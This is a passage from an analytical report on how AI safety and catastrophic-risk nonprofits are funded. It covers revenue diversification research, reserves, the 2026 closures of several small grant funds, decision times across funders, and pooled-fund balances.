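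Hager and Hung argue in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?* that each new kind of income brings drawbacks as well as protection. A charity that is good at fundraising may know nothing about government contracts, and a contract may not cover the full cost of the work. New income can also discourage existing donors, who may assume that the charity no longer needs them. But a charity with several sources has more freedom to disagree with any one of them. Hager and Hung think the advantages and disadvantages are about even, and that each organisation has to study its own case.

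Lu, Shon and Zhang (2019) found more encouraging evidence in *How Do Nonprofits Fail?*. Of the 272,729 American charities they followed between 2005 and 2015, 9,663 (3.5%) dissolved. Charities with more diverse income were less likely to dissolve, even after the researchers controlled for size, age, debt and several other differences. Young and small charities were more likely to dissolve, which is worrying because many catastrophic-risk groups are both.

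The researchers say their results show correlation, not cause. A well-run charity may find it easier to attract different kinds of income and also be less likely to close, even if diversification itself doesn't keep it alive. The researchers also couldn't tell failure from other endings, because they counted a charity as dissolved if it stopped filing tax returns for three years and permanently lost its tax exemption, which could also happen after a merger or once it had finished its work.

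The way these studies measure diversity is a bigger problem for research groups. Lu and colleagues sort income into four categories: contributions, fees for services, investments and everything else. They subtract the sum of the squared shares from one, then divide by 0.75, so a charity with all its income in one category scores 0 and a charity with income split equally among the four scores 1. SecureBio got 93% of its 2024 revenue from contributions and 4% from services. If the remaining 3% fell into one of the other two categories, SecureBio would score about 0.18.

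SecureBio would get the same 0.18 whether its contributions came from one billionaire or from fifty foundations. The effective number of funders uses the same sum of squares but counts each funder separately, so it would be about 1 with the billionaire and could be close to 50 with the foundations. A study that groups all contributions together can help SecureBio with decisions such as whether to sell more tests to AI companies, but not with whether to look for a second foundation.

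*How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Perreault, 2007) identified 144 American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50m in annual revenue by 2003. Of the 110 with good financial data, about 90% relied mainly on one type of funding, such as government money or individual donations. On average, that type supplied just over 90% of their income.

These charities usually had several funders of their main type. Youth Villages, which helps troubled children, got more than 90% of its money from state governments, but this came from a number of departments in several states. Population Services International once relied on the US Agency for International Development for more than 90% of its income. As it grew from about $4m to more than $200m a year, it added the British, German and Dutch governments and the United Nations, and could reuse what it had learned about working with aid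 agencies.

A later analysis in the Stanford Social Innovation Review found much the same. Of 297 large nonprofits founded since 1990, 269 got at least 60% of their revenue from one funding category. In *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* (2025), Kelley, Senbet and colleagues found a similar pattern among smaller organisations, with 74% of a random sample of 175 small and midsize nonprofits getting at least half their income from one category. They recommend concentrating on one or two categories and finding many funders within them.

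That advice suits a catastrophic-risk group fairly well. A research institute that knows how to write grant proposals would probably do better to approach a third foundation than to start a consultancy. But the institute can't just copy Population Services International, because there are far fewer foundations interested in engineered pandemics than governments that give aid.

The growth studies are also limited because Foster and Perreault looked only at charities that became very large, so they can't show how many others relied on one type of funding and failed. Foundations were the main funders of just two of these charities, so the sample has very few precedents for a group like Resolution, which started with a single grantmaker.

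Diversification also protects charities less when all their sources of income fall at once. *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* (Choi, 2025) used data on American nonprofits from 2004 to 2012, including the 2008 financial crisis. Charities with more diverse income had steadier revenue in normal times, but this benefit shrank during the recession. *Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk* therefore considers whether a charity's sources of income tend to fall together, rather than assuming that an equal split is safest. A small grant from a donor whose fortune is in property could protect an AI safety group more than a larger one from another Anthropic shareholder.

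### Reserves, long grants and exit grants

Choi recommends that all nonprofits keep reserves, which protect against any kind of loss, including one that hits every funder. If a nonprofit keeps spending at the same rate, its reserve will last for the number of months of spending it has saved, divided by the share of income it has lost.

| Share of income lost | With 3 months' spending saved | With 6 months' spending saved | With 12 months' spending saved |
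|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 25% | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Diversification makes a group's reserves last longer when a funder leaves. A group with six months of savings can carry on without cuts for two years after losing one of four equal funders, but for only six months after losing its sole funder.

The two departures suggest how long a group's savings might need to last. If a group lost all its income when FTX collapsed, waited for Open Philanthropy's pause to end and then waited six more weeks for a decision, it would have needed about four months of savings. A nuclear group whose MacArthur money ran out at the end of 2023, and which got its next grant in the consortium's first round, would have waited about two years. If MacArthur had supplied half its income, it would have needed savings equal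 to a full year's spending.

Few small groups can save that much, and they may have good reasons not to try. Money in the bank isn't paying for research, and an evaluator who sees a long runway may decide that another applicant needs the grant more. A funder can remove this penalty by saying in advance that it won't count a reserve of, say, six months against a grantee. A reserve may also be unusable if it came from the funder that failed. 1Day Sooner had $350,000 in the bank when FTX failed, but the money had come from FTX and the group didn't feel free to spend it.

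A multi-year grant can serve as a reserve if the funder pays it early. If a funder promises a group $3m over three years, pays $1m a year and fails just after the first payment, the group loses $2m. Had the funder paid the full $3m at the start, the group would still have the money, although a bankruptcy could expose it to a clawback. ProPublica's multi-year grant came in instalments, so its length gave no protection once the foundation was in trouble.

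Funders may prefer to pay in instalments because they can stop if the project goes badly and keep the unpaid money invested in the meantime. One compromise would be to pay each instalment a year before the grantee needs it. The funder could still stop paying, but the grantee would have about a year to find another funder.

Exit grants help only when a funder chooses to leave and can still pay, so they would not have helped FTX's grantees. They work best when they give a group money it can spend freely while it looks for other donors, which MacArthur's final grants did only in part. A funder that supplies more than half of a group's income could agree on exit terms at the start, such as a year's notice and a final payment worth six months of support. If the funder might run out of money, a cautious grantee would ask for that final payment in advance and keep it in a separate account.

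## How long the vehicles last

A second funder can help in an emergency only if it still exists. In 2026 Longview closed its Emerging Challenges Fund, EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund, and the AI Safety Fund, which several AI companies had funded, appeared to be winding down. In the same year Coefficient, the funder that such pools are supposed to balance, more than doubled its AI safety giving.

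### The Emerging Challenges Fund

Longview Philanthropy launched its public fund in August 2022 and closed it four years later. By then more than 2,000 people had contributed and the fund had granted over $3.5m. Longview said in its closing notice that it would rather spend the time such a fund takes on advising major donors, which it considers its strength. Donations received by 30 September 2026 will go into a final grant round.

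Donors were still interested in 2025, when they gave $1.5m, equal to about two fifths of everything the fund granted in its lifetime. As late as November of that year, Longview Philanthropy (2025), in *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, was asking for more to spend on organisations it would investigate in 2026. But Longview had by then directed over $50m that year across all its services. One new client giving $1.5m would have brought in as much as the fund's 2,171 donors, and Longview would have had to report to only one person.

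That comparison leaves out diversity of funding, which a single rich client can't provide however much they give. When Longview chose grants for this fund, it asked whether a project would benefit from diverse funding, since a group with 2,000 individual backers can more easily show that it is independent of major funders and the AI industry.

The fund may also have become more work for Longview over time. Giving What We Can wrote the fund's grant reports and public updates until November 2023, when it stepped back so that it could judge the fund more impartially. Longview then took full responsibility for the fund, including the public reporting as well as the grants.

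### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, when few other funders made AI safety grants. It made more than 820 grants worth about $35m, many of them to individuals and new projects. It closed in August 2026 but had nearly stopped making grants well before then. According to Manifund, the fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, worth $5m to $6m annually, but only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2m.

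The fund's problem had once been a lack of money. A 2023 appeal, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, sought $2.7m for the fund over six months in which the fund expected only $720,000 in donations. When the fund closed, it had about $3.7m left, three times what it had given away in 2025.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gives several reasons for the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and adds that the other managers may not agree with all of them. Other grantmakers now run large programmes for the kinds of projects the fund supported. The managers also had other work they thought would do more good than making grants directly; Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons.

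Parikh's remaining complaint was about legal and administrative friction. In July 2025 EA Funds merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* told applicants to expect little outward change, but grant recommendations would go through the Centre's internal review. Many of the grants that most excited Parikh were legally awkward because they went to individuals, companies, or work close to policy advocacy. Some also put the Centre's reputation at risk. These grants took disproportionate time, and Parikh began narrowing what the fund would consider to what the Centre could handle. Parikh thinks the Centre's caution is reasonable but didn't want to work that way.

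The merger may help explain the fall in giving, though Parikh doesn't make that link. EA Funds stopped making grants in June and July 2025, according to *EA Funds’ Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July*. But two lost months can't account for a fall of nearly 80%, because at the rate of the other ten months the fund would still have given only about $1.4m in a full year. The managers' shrinking interest and the extra friction probably mattered more than the pause.

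The fund's earlier attempt to become independent had also made it harder to run. When EA Funds began separating from Open Philanthropy in 2023, Parikh, writing as calebp, warned that it would have to spend much more time fundraising. Parikh had already found it difficult to hire fund managers and expected to struggle to replace the two chairs who were leaving because they worked at Open Philanthropy. The separation was meant to make small and medium-sized projects less reliant on a single funder, but it did so partly by taking money and experienced people away from the fund those projects would turn to.

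### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund started with a much broader group of backers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, established it in October 2023 with more than $10m. All four companies contributed, as did Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations.

The Meridian Institute managed the AI Safety Fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum then took over. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 groups that had received more than $5m between them, chosen from over 100 proposals. They included SecureBio, which was to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm.

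The fund has named no new grantees since. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to narrowly defined research on urgent problems. The Forum hasn't announced a closure, but Manifund thinks the fund is probably winding down. The Forum still lists the fund's size as $10m-plus, as it did at the start, so the backers don't seem to have added much.

The AI Safety Fund continued after losing its administrator but may close when its initial funding runs out. Having at least eight backers made the fund less likely to collapse if one left, but didn't give any of them a reason to contribute again.

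### A recommender with nothing to recommend

Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund relied on only two funds, which closed within a few months of each other. Of the eight possible replacements, only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for an evaluation in 2026.

Giving What We Can aimed to have the results of that evaluation ready by December. On its page about the nuclear fund, it says it doesn't currently recommend the fund because it hasn't yet investigated it.

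Gifts that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 still go to the two closing funds, which had each planned a last grant round. Some later gifts will wait for the evaluations planned for early 2027, and the usual quarterly payments should resume in the second quarter of that year. A gift made in October could sit unused for six months. Giving What We Can would rather wait than make a poorly informed choice. It lists other funds for donors who want their money spent sooner, but it hasn't evaluated any of them.

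Longview's closing notice made the problem slightly worse by directing donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, which had itself given some of its money to the Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview acknowledged this, and also that it had not examined the Risks and Resilience Fund in depth. A donor who followed the advice in October would have given to a fund that had just lost both of its recipients.

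*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* also records that Giving What We Can was still basing its recommendations on its 2023 reports on both funds, although it planned new evaluations. In the meantime, the Long-Term Future Fund's giving had fallen by nearly four fifths. Giving What We Can relied on the fund until it closed with $3.7m unspent. An evaluation of a grantmaking team can go out of date quickly when the team is a few people with other jobs.

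### What has taken their place

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on the day it announced the closure. Parikh could have given the new team the old fund's name, but thought the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that the new team should earn its own reputation. Giving What We Can takes the same view in *Effective Altruism Funds* and won't apply its 2023 verdict to the new fund. It hopes to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once there are some grants to review.

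Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis, runs the new fund full-time. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the fund typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000 to people starting something new, and it is always open to applications. It preserves what Parikh most wanted to save, a well-known place where someone with a promising idea can apply at any time without an introduction. But the new fund is narrower, and supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI.

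The old managers gave about $0.9m of their remaining money to the new Transformative AI Fund, so that Lundin could start making grants before raising any money. At the old fund's average of about $43,000 a grant, that would pay for roughly 20 projects. The managers kept control of the other $2.8m for their own final grants and planned to distribute most of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons, the shared grant platform.

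Giving What We Can sees the $0.9m gift as a good sign, because the managers could have granted the money themselves. That is fair, but Parikh also had practical reasons for the gift. It let the managers finish spending without lowering their standards, and Parikh was going to advise the new fund.

The larger payment raised a question about conflicts of interest because Habryka was helping to send the fund's money to his own platform. Lightcone waived its 5% fee, worth about $100,000 on a $2m contribution. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* welcomed this but thought the bigger risk was bias in who received the grants, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

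On 1 November, nearly three months after the Transformative AI Fund launched, Manifund found no public record of any grant by it. This may only reflect slow reporting, because EA Funds' database listed no third-quarter grants for any of its funds. The application form carried a warning of longer waits than usual, and the fund has promised its first quarterly report before the end of the year.

Other potential replacements have struggled to become permanent. Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced the AI Risk Mitigation Fund as a spin-off in 2023, but it has published no grants on its website and only considers projects it finds itself. Grantmaking.ai, a new programme at Manifund, divided $1m among 33 of 581 applicants in 2026 and has not announced a second round. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an earlier defence of the Long-Term Future Fund,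 warned that proposed alternatives "often die quickly" or end up doing less than their founders intended.

### Why small funds are hard to keep going

Small grants take a lot of work relative to their size. Someone has to read the application, check for legal problems, arrange the payment and follow up, whether the grant is $40,000 or $4m. The averages below come from the funds' own totals and Manifund's figures.

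| Vehicle | Period | Average grant | Grants needed to give away $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017 to 2026 | $43,000 | 23 |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | 2025 | About $250,000 | 4 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $390,000 | 2 to 3 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI and broader catastrophic risks | 2025 | $1.76m | Fewer than 1 |

A small fund also has trouble paying for the staff it needs. If a full-time head costs $200,000 a year, that is equal to 4% of the grants at a fund that gives away $5m, but 17% at one that gives $1.2m. The obvious way to save money is to rely on people who work part-time, as the Long-Term Future Fund did.

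Parikh thinks part-time managers also make better decisions, because full-time grantmakers spend little time doing research or building organisations and so rarely develop the deep understanding needed to back a good idea that everyone else has overlooked. But people who are good at research or building organisations have other work worth doing. The Long-Term Future Fund chose its managers for their other work, and they gave that work as one reason for the fund's closure. The Transformative AI Fund has made the opposite choice and should be less likely to lose its manager to a second job, though for now it depends heavily on one person.

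Having several small funds helps if they close for different reasons. Suppose each has a 20% chance of closing in any year. Any one fund then has only about a 33% chance of still being open after five years, but the chance that at least one of three will be open is about 70%. But the 2026 closures weren't independent. As more money flowed into AI safety, advising rich donors and building new grant systems became more valuable, and the people running small public funds had more reason to leave. The same growth drew attention away from both the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

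### Closing in good order

These closures were more orderly than the sudden collapse of FTX. Longview gave donors a deadline and planned a final round. The Long-Term Future Fund kept considering its existing applicants and, if they had given permission, copied their applications to Lightcone Commons so they didn't have to reapply. The fund's managers are still making grants elsewhere, and its money helped start a successor.

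Closing a fund can make sense once its managers have lost enthusiasm. A fund that makes 20 grants a year while holding millions of dollars isn't much use to applicants, and donors may assume it is still working at full strength. Closing it releases the money and makes it clear to applicants and donors that they should look elsewhere.

An orderly closure protects donations already made but does much less for someone who needs a grant two years later. Longview's regular donors have to choose somewhere else to give, and some will presumably stop giving. Applicants may also get fewer separate opinions than before. Parikh, Habryka and Lundin all serve as evaluators on Lightcone Commons, so the same person could evaluate someone's requests to both the platform and the Transformative AI Fund.

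These managers left when money was plentiful and other funders were expanding, so their departure did relatively little damage. In a crash they might be willing to come back, but they would have to recruit staff, find donors and earn a recommendation again. Even without any urgency, Giving What We Can expects to need several months just to find new teams it trusts.

A funder can reduce this uncertainty by stating how long its money should last. In September 2026, Jan Beckers, the German investor behind the GTR AI Safety Fund, committed €50m over three to seven years, which gives applicants some reason to expect the fund to be open in 2029. Such promises aren't always reliable. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20m a year for AI safety. According to Manifund, the money seems never to have materialised, and the announcement has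 disappeared from the foundation's website.

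## Whether more funders slow decisions

Even a long-running fund can answer a particular applicant too late. In 2026 Apart Research, an AI safety group, planned six months of tests on whether AI models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office needed the results before 2 August, when it was due to gain the power to enforce its rules for advanced models. Founders Pledge arranged $200,000 for the work, half from its pooled Global Catastrophic Risks Fund and half from its community. If Apart had relied on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main Round, it would have received a decision on 30 September, eight weeks after the results were needed.

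Adding funders affects three kinds of delay differently: the time a funding vehicle takes to decide, the weeks applicants can lose writing to one funder after another, and the months money can sit in a pool after donors give it.

### How long applicants wait

Most of the decision times below come from Manifund. The exception is a $10m call for proposals on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe, which Astralis ran with Macroscopic. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes the call. Times run from the deadline, or from the application if there was no deadline.

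| Vehicle | Whose money | Time to a decision | Promised or observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants, up to $20,000 | Coefficient Giving, among others | 5 days on average | Observed |
| Manifund | Donors to projects and to regrantors | Days; about a week at its Falcon Fund | Promised |
| BlueDot career transition grants, up to $200,000 | Coefficient Giving, among others | 12 days on average | Observed |
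| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers | 21 days for a first answer | Promised |
| BlueDot seed grants, $20,000 to $200,000 | Coefficient Giving, among others | About 4 weeks | Promised |
| Transformative AI Fund | Donations from the public | 6 to 8 weeks, but currently longer | Promised |
| Astralis and Macroscopic's call | More than a dozen donors, plus Macroscopic | Up to 8 weeks | Promised |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | At least six funders | 2 months | Promised |
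| Lightcone Commons, first round | At least six funders | 10 weeks or less for one known grantee | Observed |
| Coefficient Giving, open calls | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | Up to 3 months | Promised |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 Main Round | Tallinn and Moskovitz | 161 days | Observed |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI call | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | No awards announced after 168 days | Observed |

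The promises deserve some scepticism. Schmidt Sciences had planned to decide in the summer but still hadn't announced any awards by 1 November, though it may have told the winners privately. Lightcone Commons, which closed applications on 23 August and aimed to finish by 23 October, came closer to its schedule. On 1 November the prediction-market company Manifold Markets said the platform's funders had decided to give it $275,000. Lightcone Commons had published its report on the round by 14 November, so the round was at most three weeks late.

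The number of funders doesn't explain the order of the table. Beckers and the Schmidts each fund a programme from a single fortune, but one promises an answer in three weeks and the other has taken more than five months. Lightcone Commons had more funders than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and 15 evaluators to its 12, but took less than half as long. These vehicles fund different things, so the comparison can't rule out that adding a funder to any one of them would slow it down, but other differences between them outweigh any such effect.

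Outside this field, much larger groups of donors have decided together very quickly. In October 2025, 35 families met in California for the Audacious Project, a shared funding programme housed at the conference organisation TED. They committed $1.03bn to more than a dozen nonprofits in two days, according to AP's *TED’s Audacious Project raised $1B from donors in 2 days* (2026). The programme had already spent more than a year choosing the nonprofits and helping them improve their plans. This preparation took up almost all of the wait, and a single donor giving such large sums might also have wanted it. Some applicants waited much longer, such as Tiko, a health nonprofit in Africa that succeeded only on its third application.

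### What makes a round slow

Fixed deadlines account for much of the difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund holds its main round once a year, so a project that becomes ready at a random time waits about six months for the next deadline and another five months for an answer. BlueDot and Manifund take applications continuously, so their applicants skip the first wait.

More frequent rounds make decisions much faster. At launch, Lightcone Commons planned a round every three months with two months of evaluation, so a project would wait an average of three and a half months between being ready and getting a decision. It now aims for a round every month. According to Manifund, Habryka hopes this will cut the average wait to two or three weeks. But applications for the second round are due three weeks before it ends. If monthly rounds kept that gap, the average wait would be about five weeks,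 so Habryka would also have to shorten the evaluation to reach two or three.

Evaluation accounts for little of the time it takes to reach a decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked each of its twelve evaluators for about 30 hours, or 360 hours in total, which one person could work in nine weeks. Some evaluators spent three times as long, but even that is little more than two full-time weeks of work in 23 weeks. The rest of the time went on fitting the work around other jobs, holding meetings and waiting for other people to decide.

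Mowshowitz complains that the fund's procedures required evaluators to revisit every application several times and do many small tasks spread over the round. Lightcone Commons dropped the requirement to review every application, which may be why it could use more evaluators and still finish sooner. It also had less money to allocate, about $45m compared with $63m.

Arguments about what the Survival and Flourishing Fund should support slowed its round as well. In September the head of Survival and Flourishing Corp acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, a backlash from some evaluators and delays in decisions. But the fund had planned from the start to announce its grants in September, so these problems can't explain most of the five months. Moskovitz's arrival as a second funder can't either, unless the organisers had allowed extra time for it.

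Grant size also affects how long decisions take. BlueDot offers the cleanest comparison because it makes both small and larger grants. Its rapid grants average about $3,000 and take five days, while its career transition grants average about $59,000 and take twelve. A bigger grant justifies more questions, and supporting a career change involves more uncertainty than paying for a trip. But large grants can also be decided quickly when staff already know what they want. Coefficient negotiated its $160m grant to Resolution in six weeks, about half the time it allows for an ordinary application to its open calls.

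Small rounds can also be slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's three themed rounds for 2026 have only $2m to $4m each. The climate change round closed on 10 June, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations in November. Its applicants therefore faced the same five-month wait as those in a round many times the size.

Legal checks add delays that applicants rarely see. Paying an established American charity is fairly simple, but a funder supporting an individual has to show that the work counts as charitable, and some payments abroad are harder still. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* warns that sending money to Russia or India is nearly impossible. Legal difficulties of this kind were one reason the Long-Term Future Fund closed.

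It may also help explain why the Transformative AI Fund, its successor, promises an answer in six to eight weeks while Manifund's Falcon Fund promises one in about a week. Both depend mainly on one person's judgement and make grants of up to about $150,000. But the Falcon Fund had made only five grants by late September, and answering in about a week is much easier with few applicants.

### Faster grants inside a slow process

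*SFF is very suboptimal*, written by an evaluator, rates the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speed as poor. Some organisations can wait, but others can't start or expand until they have at least a year's money. Both the facts and an applicant's plans can change in five months. Applicants also can't plan around a likely grant. In 2026 the fund estimated $14m to $28m for the Main Round but recommended more than $56m.

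The head of Survival and Flourishing Corp replied to the essay that speculation grants exist to get money out sooner. Speculation grantors approved more than $8m in April and May 2026, about an eighth of what the Main Round recommended four months later. A group that needed $50,000 to keep a researcher could therefore have had an answer in the spring.

Speculation grants are much less help to a group that needs $1m, which is at least twice a typical grantor's whole budget. The group could ask several grantors, but it would then be running a small fundraising campaign. The grants therefore speed up decisions on small projects, while most of the fund's money still goes out on the slow schedule.

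Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka ran in 2023, tried to make the round itself faster. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* set a long-term goal of answering most applicants within two weeks, with a less ambitious target for the first round. According to a reply in *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, the programme and the S-process paid five evaluators $20,000 each, and running the round probably took around eight months of staff time. The evaluators' fees came to about 1% of the $9.6m that Lightspeed organised, and staff pay was an additional cost. The reply left open whether running more rounds would be sustainable.

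### When a project needs several funders

Lightspeed's announcement also makes a good case that more funders cause delay. Donors play what it calls "donor-chicken", each waiting to see whether another will pay first. Meanwhile, the applicant can't commit to a plan. A small experiment that should take a few weeks can take months if each step needs a new grant. The decision times of individual funding vehicles don't measure this delay, because each funder may answer promptly but make its grant depend on someone else's.

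Whether extra funders speed up or delay a project depends on how many of them it needs. Suppose three funders will all say yes, and each is equally likely to answer at any time between one and five months. A single funder would take three months on average. A project that can start with any one of the grants will wait about two months, but a project that needs all three will wait about four.

Conditional grants, such as matching pledges, tend to make projects wait longer. The cost-sharing rule on Lightcone Commons can prevent a standoff in which each funder waits for the others to commit, but the round then has to wait for its slowest funder to approve.

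A large funder can also avoid the problem by paying for the whole project. The grantee could then start work, and the funder could still let others take over part of the cost later. Small funders can do something similar by paying for a first stage without conditions, as many regrantors do.

### The work of applying

More funders give applicants more chances, but can also mean more applications to write. Lightcone Commons says that people seeking charitable grants often have to apply to dozens of funders, adapting the proposal each time to what the funder understands and requires. This claim is about charity in general, and Lightcone is advertising a solution, but small catastrophic-risk groups do face a long list of possible funders with different rules.

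Several of these funders now ask for little at first. BlueDot estimates 15 minutes for a rapid grant application and 45 for its other grants. The GTR AI Safety Fund asks for one to three pages and a CV, and the Astralis Foundation said its first form should take under an hour if the applicant already had a project in mind. Someone could apply to all of these in a day or two. The larger burden comes later, when several funders ask for calls, budgets, references and reports.

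The Survival and Flourishing Fund is at the other extreme. *SFF is very suboptimal* calls its application form exceptionally long and argues that it deters some promising projects from applying. Its author also wrote that applicants now have to submit a second application explaining why they need money quickly, even if they don't. The company replied that the request for a speculation grant is part of the same form, and that applicants can leave the question about urgency blank.

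Most of the effort goes into applications that fail. If each of the nearly 500 applications for the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' first 12 grants took ten hours, applicants spent about 5,000 hours in total, or more than 400 per grant. At $50 an hour, that work was worth $250,000, or nearly 5% of the $5.44m distributed, not counting whatever the funders spent on the process.

Short forms don't remove this burden when grants are small. If each took two hours, which is again only a guess, Grantmaking.ai's 581 applications would have used about $58,000 worth of applicants' time, or nearly 6% of the $1m it gave away. Funders have little reason to notice this because the time isn't theirs.

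Sharing applications is a better remedy because it lets one application reach several funders. Lightcone Commons imports applications from other programmes, so a group that had just missed out on Grantmaking.ai's $1m could be considered for a share of about $45m without starting again. Grantmaking.ai's reviewers had endorsed 91 projects. If the 33 winners were all among them, another 58 had an endorsement but no grant, and a second funder should want to see those applications.

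Specialised programmes can also share the system, as the Epistemics Fund does. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people, ran its first round by email and funded eight of more than 100 applicants. It moved to Lightcone Commons for its second round.

Shared applications have limits. A proposal written for a funder that makes $30,000 grants may not explain what the group would do with $500,000, so it helps that applicants can edit their answers on the platform. Lightcone Commons also warns groups against submitting two projects that they couldn't carry out together, because different funders might each pay for one. And if the same few people read the shared applications, the applicant saves time but gets few new opinions.

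Easier applications can also move the burden from applicants to evaluators. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its latest Starting Grants, 60% more than a year earlier, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. The expected budget would pay for about 373. Mari Moora, a former evaluator, thinks AI is a major cause of the increase and says the average quality hasn't risen. The council had also opened the grants to many more researchers, so AI can't be the only cause.

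This supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund's argument that a shorter form would attract more careless applications. But a long form is a weaker barrier now that applicants can ask an AI model to fill it in. Screening applications may work better. Coefficient automatically filters out submissions to Project Tailwind that appear to be AI-generated, though such a filter could also reject a good founder who used AI to improve their English.

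### Money waiting in a pool

Money given to a pooled fund may take a long time to reach grantees. Founders Pledge reports that in 2025 its fund received $8.25m, granted $1.68m (about a fifth as much), and held $7.46m on 3 December.

A donor could fairly call this idle money. The fund exists to act on urgent risks, and it asked for more donations in its annual report on the page after it disclosed the balance. The staff may also have lacked the time to spend so much. Their ten grants in 2025 averaged about $168,000, and at that size they would need about 45 to use up $7.46m. They could make larger grants, but a team used to judging a $200,000 dialogue might reasonably hesitate before giving one group $2m.

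The balance looks much better given when the gifts arrived. The fund's all-time totals imply that it began 2025 with only about $0.8m, so it gave away twice its opening balance during the year. Founders Pledge describes funding as strong in late 2025, which suggests that much of the $7.46m arrived only weeks before the December count, too late for a careful grantmaker to have spent it.

The balance could also serve as a reserve. Founders Pledge says that crises often come without warning and need an immediate response. According to the fund's donation page, *Founders Pledge*, managers review grants quarterly but can pay sooner when an opportunity is urgent. They can do so only if the fund already has the money, so a reserve makes decisions faster.

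But Founders Pledge doesn't present the catastrophic-risk fund as a reserve. It says the fund "deploys capital now", and it has a separate Patient Philanthropy Fund that invests donations and may hold them for decades. The catastrophic-risk fund should keep enough for emergencies, but a balance that stayed near $7m would be hard to reconcile with its plan to spend most of the money soon.

Its 2026 grants so far give only a partial answer. The fund supplied about $0.96m of the $1.16m in AI grants that Founders Pledge announced for the first half of the year. Founders Pledge reports that in October the fund made three more grants, worth $250,000 in total, for dialogues on AI and nuclear weapons, research on how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear war, and a study of an independent centre to monitor satellites. These grants total about $1.21m, or 16% of the December balance. The true total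 may be higher, because the AI announcement left out any nuclear or biosecurity grants from the same months. But to have spent even 80% of the balance, the fund would need to have made about $4.8m more in grants.

Payment can take just as long when there is only one funder. By late September the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750m in grant agreements across all its programmes but had paid out only about $200m, according to a report that Manifund cites. Some of that gap is presumably planned instalments, which grantees can count on, whereas no grantee can count on donations that a pool has not yet allocated.

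Lightcone Commons avoids building up a balance by letting funders keep their money until the grants are settled, so they can go on investing it in the meantime. The arrangement is less secure for applicants than a pool, because money already in the Founders Pledge fund has to go to grants eventually, while a funder who leaves a round may never give the money away.

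## Whether more funders blur the mission

New funders have their own interests, which can cause a funding vehicle or a grantee to drift from its mission. A vehicle may begin to support other causes because its donors care about them. Grantees may also reshape their work to please several funders, even when each funder has a clear mission.

To show that a funding vehicle had drifted from its mission, someone would have to compare its grants before and after a donor joined, find out who paid for any new subjects, and check whether the old ones lost out. Growth makes this harder to judge. If a fund grows from $30m to $60m and spends $10m of the new money on climate change and the rest on its original cause, that cause falls from 100% to 83% of the budget but gets $20m more than before.

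The best evidence of whether a grantee's mission has drifted would be a plan it wrote before it started looking for money. If the grantee then dropped work that no funder had asked about and added projects that only one funder wanted, it probably drifted. Its funders may not notice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant, and leaves any reporting rules to whichever organisation pays out the money.

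### The Freedom Track's $31m

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 Main Round, in which Moskovitz joined Tallinn, is a good place to look for mission drift in a funding vehicle. Its evaluators worked in three tracks, and the results were very different from the fund's advance estimates. The estimates below come from the fund, and the results come from Manifund.

| Track | Purpose | Evaluators | Estimate | Recommended |
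|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Anything that helps humanity survive and flourish | 6 | $10m to $20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom | Preventing concentrations of power | 3 | $2m to $4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness | Using AI to help people who have little power | 3 | $2m to $4m | $8.02m |
| Artificial evaluator | Averaging the other evaluators' curves | None | No estimate | $10.40m |

Liron Shapira, a podcast host and Main Track evaluator, described the two specialised tracks in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026). The Freedom Track covers free speech, privacy, private property and the independence of self-governing territories. The Fairness Track covers AI monopolies and giving more of the world's people a say in how companies and governments use AI.

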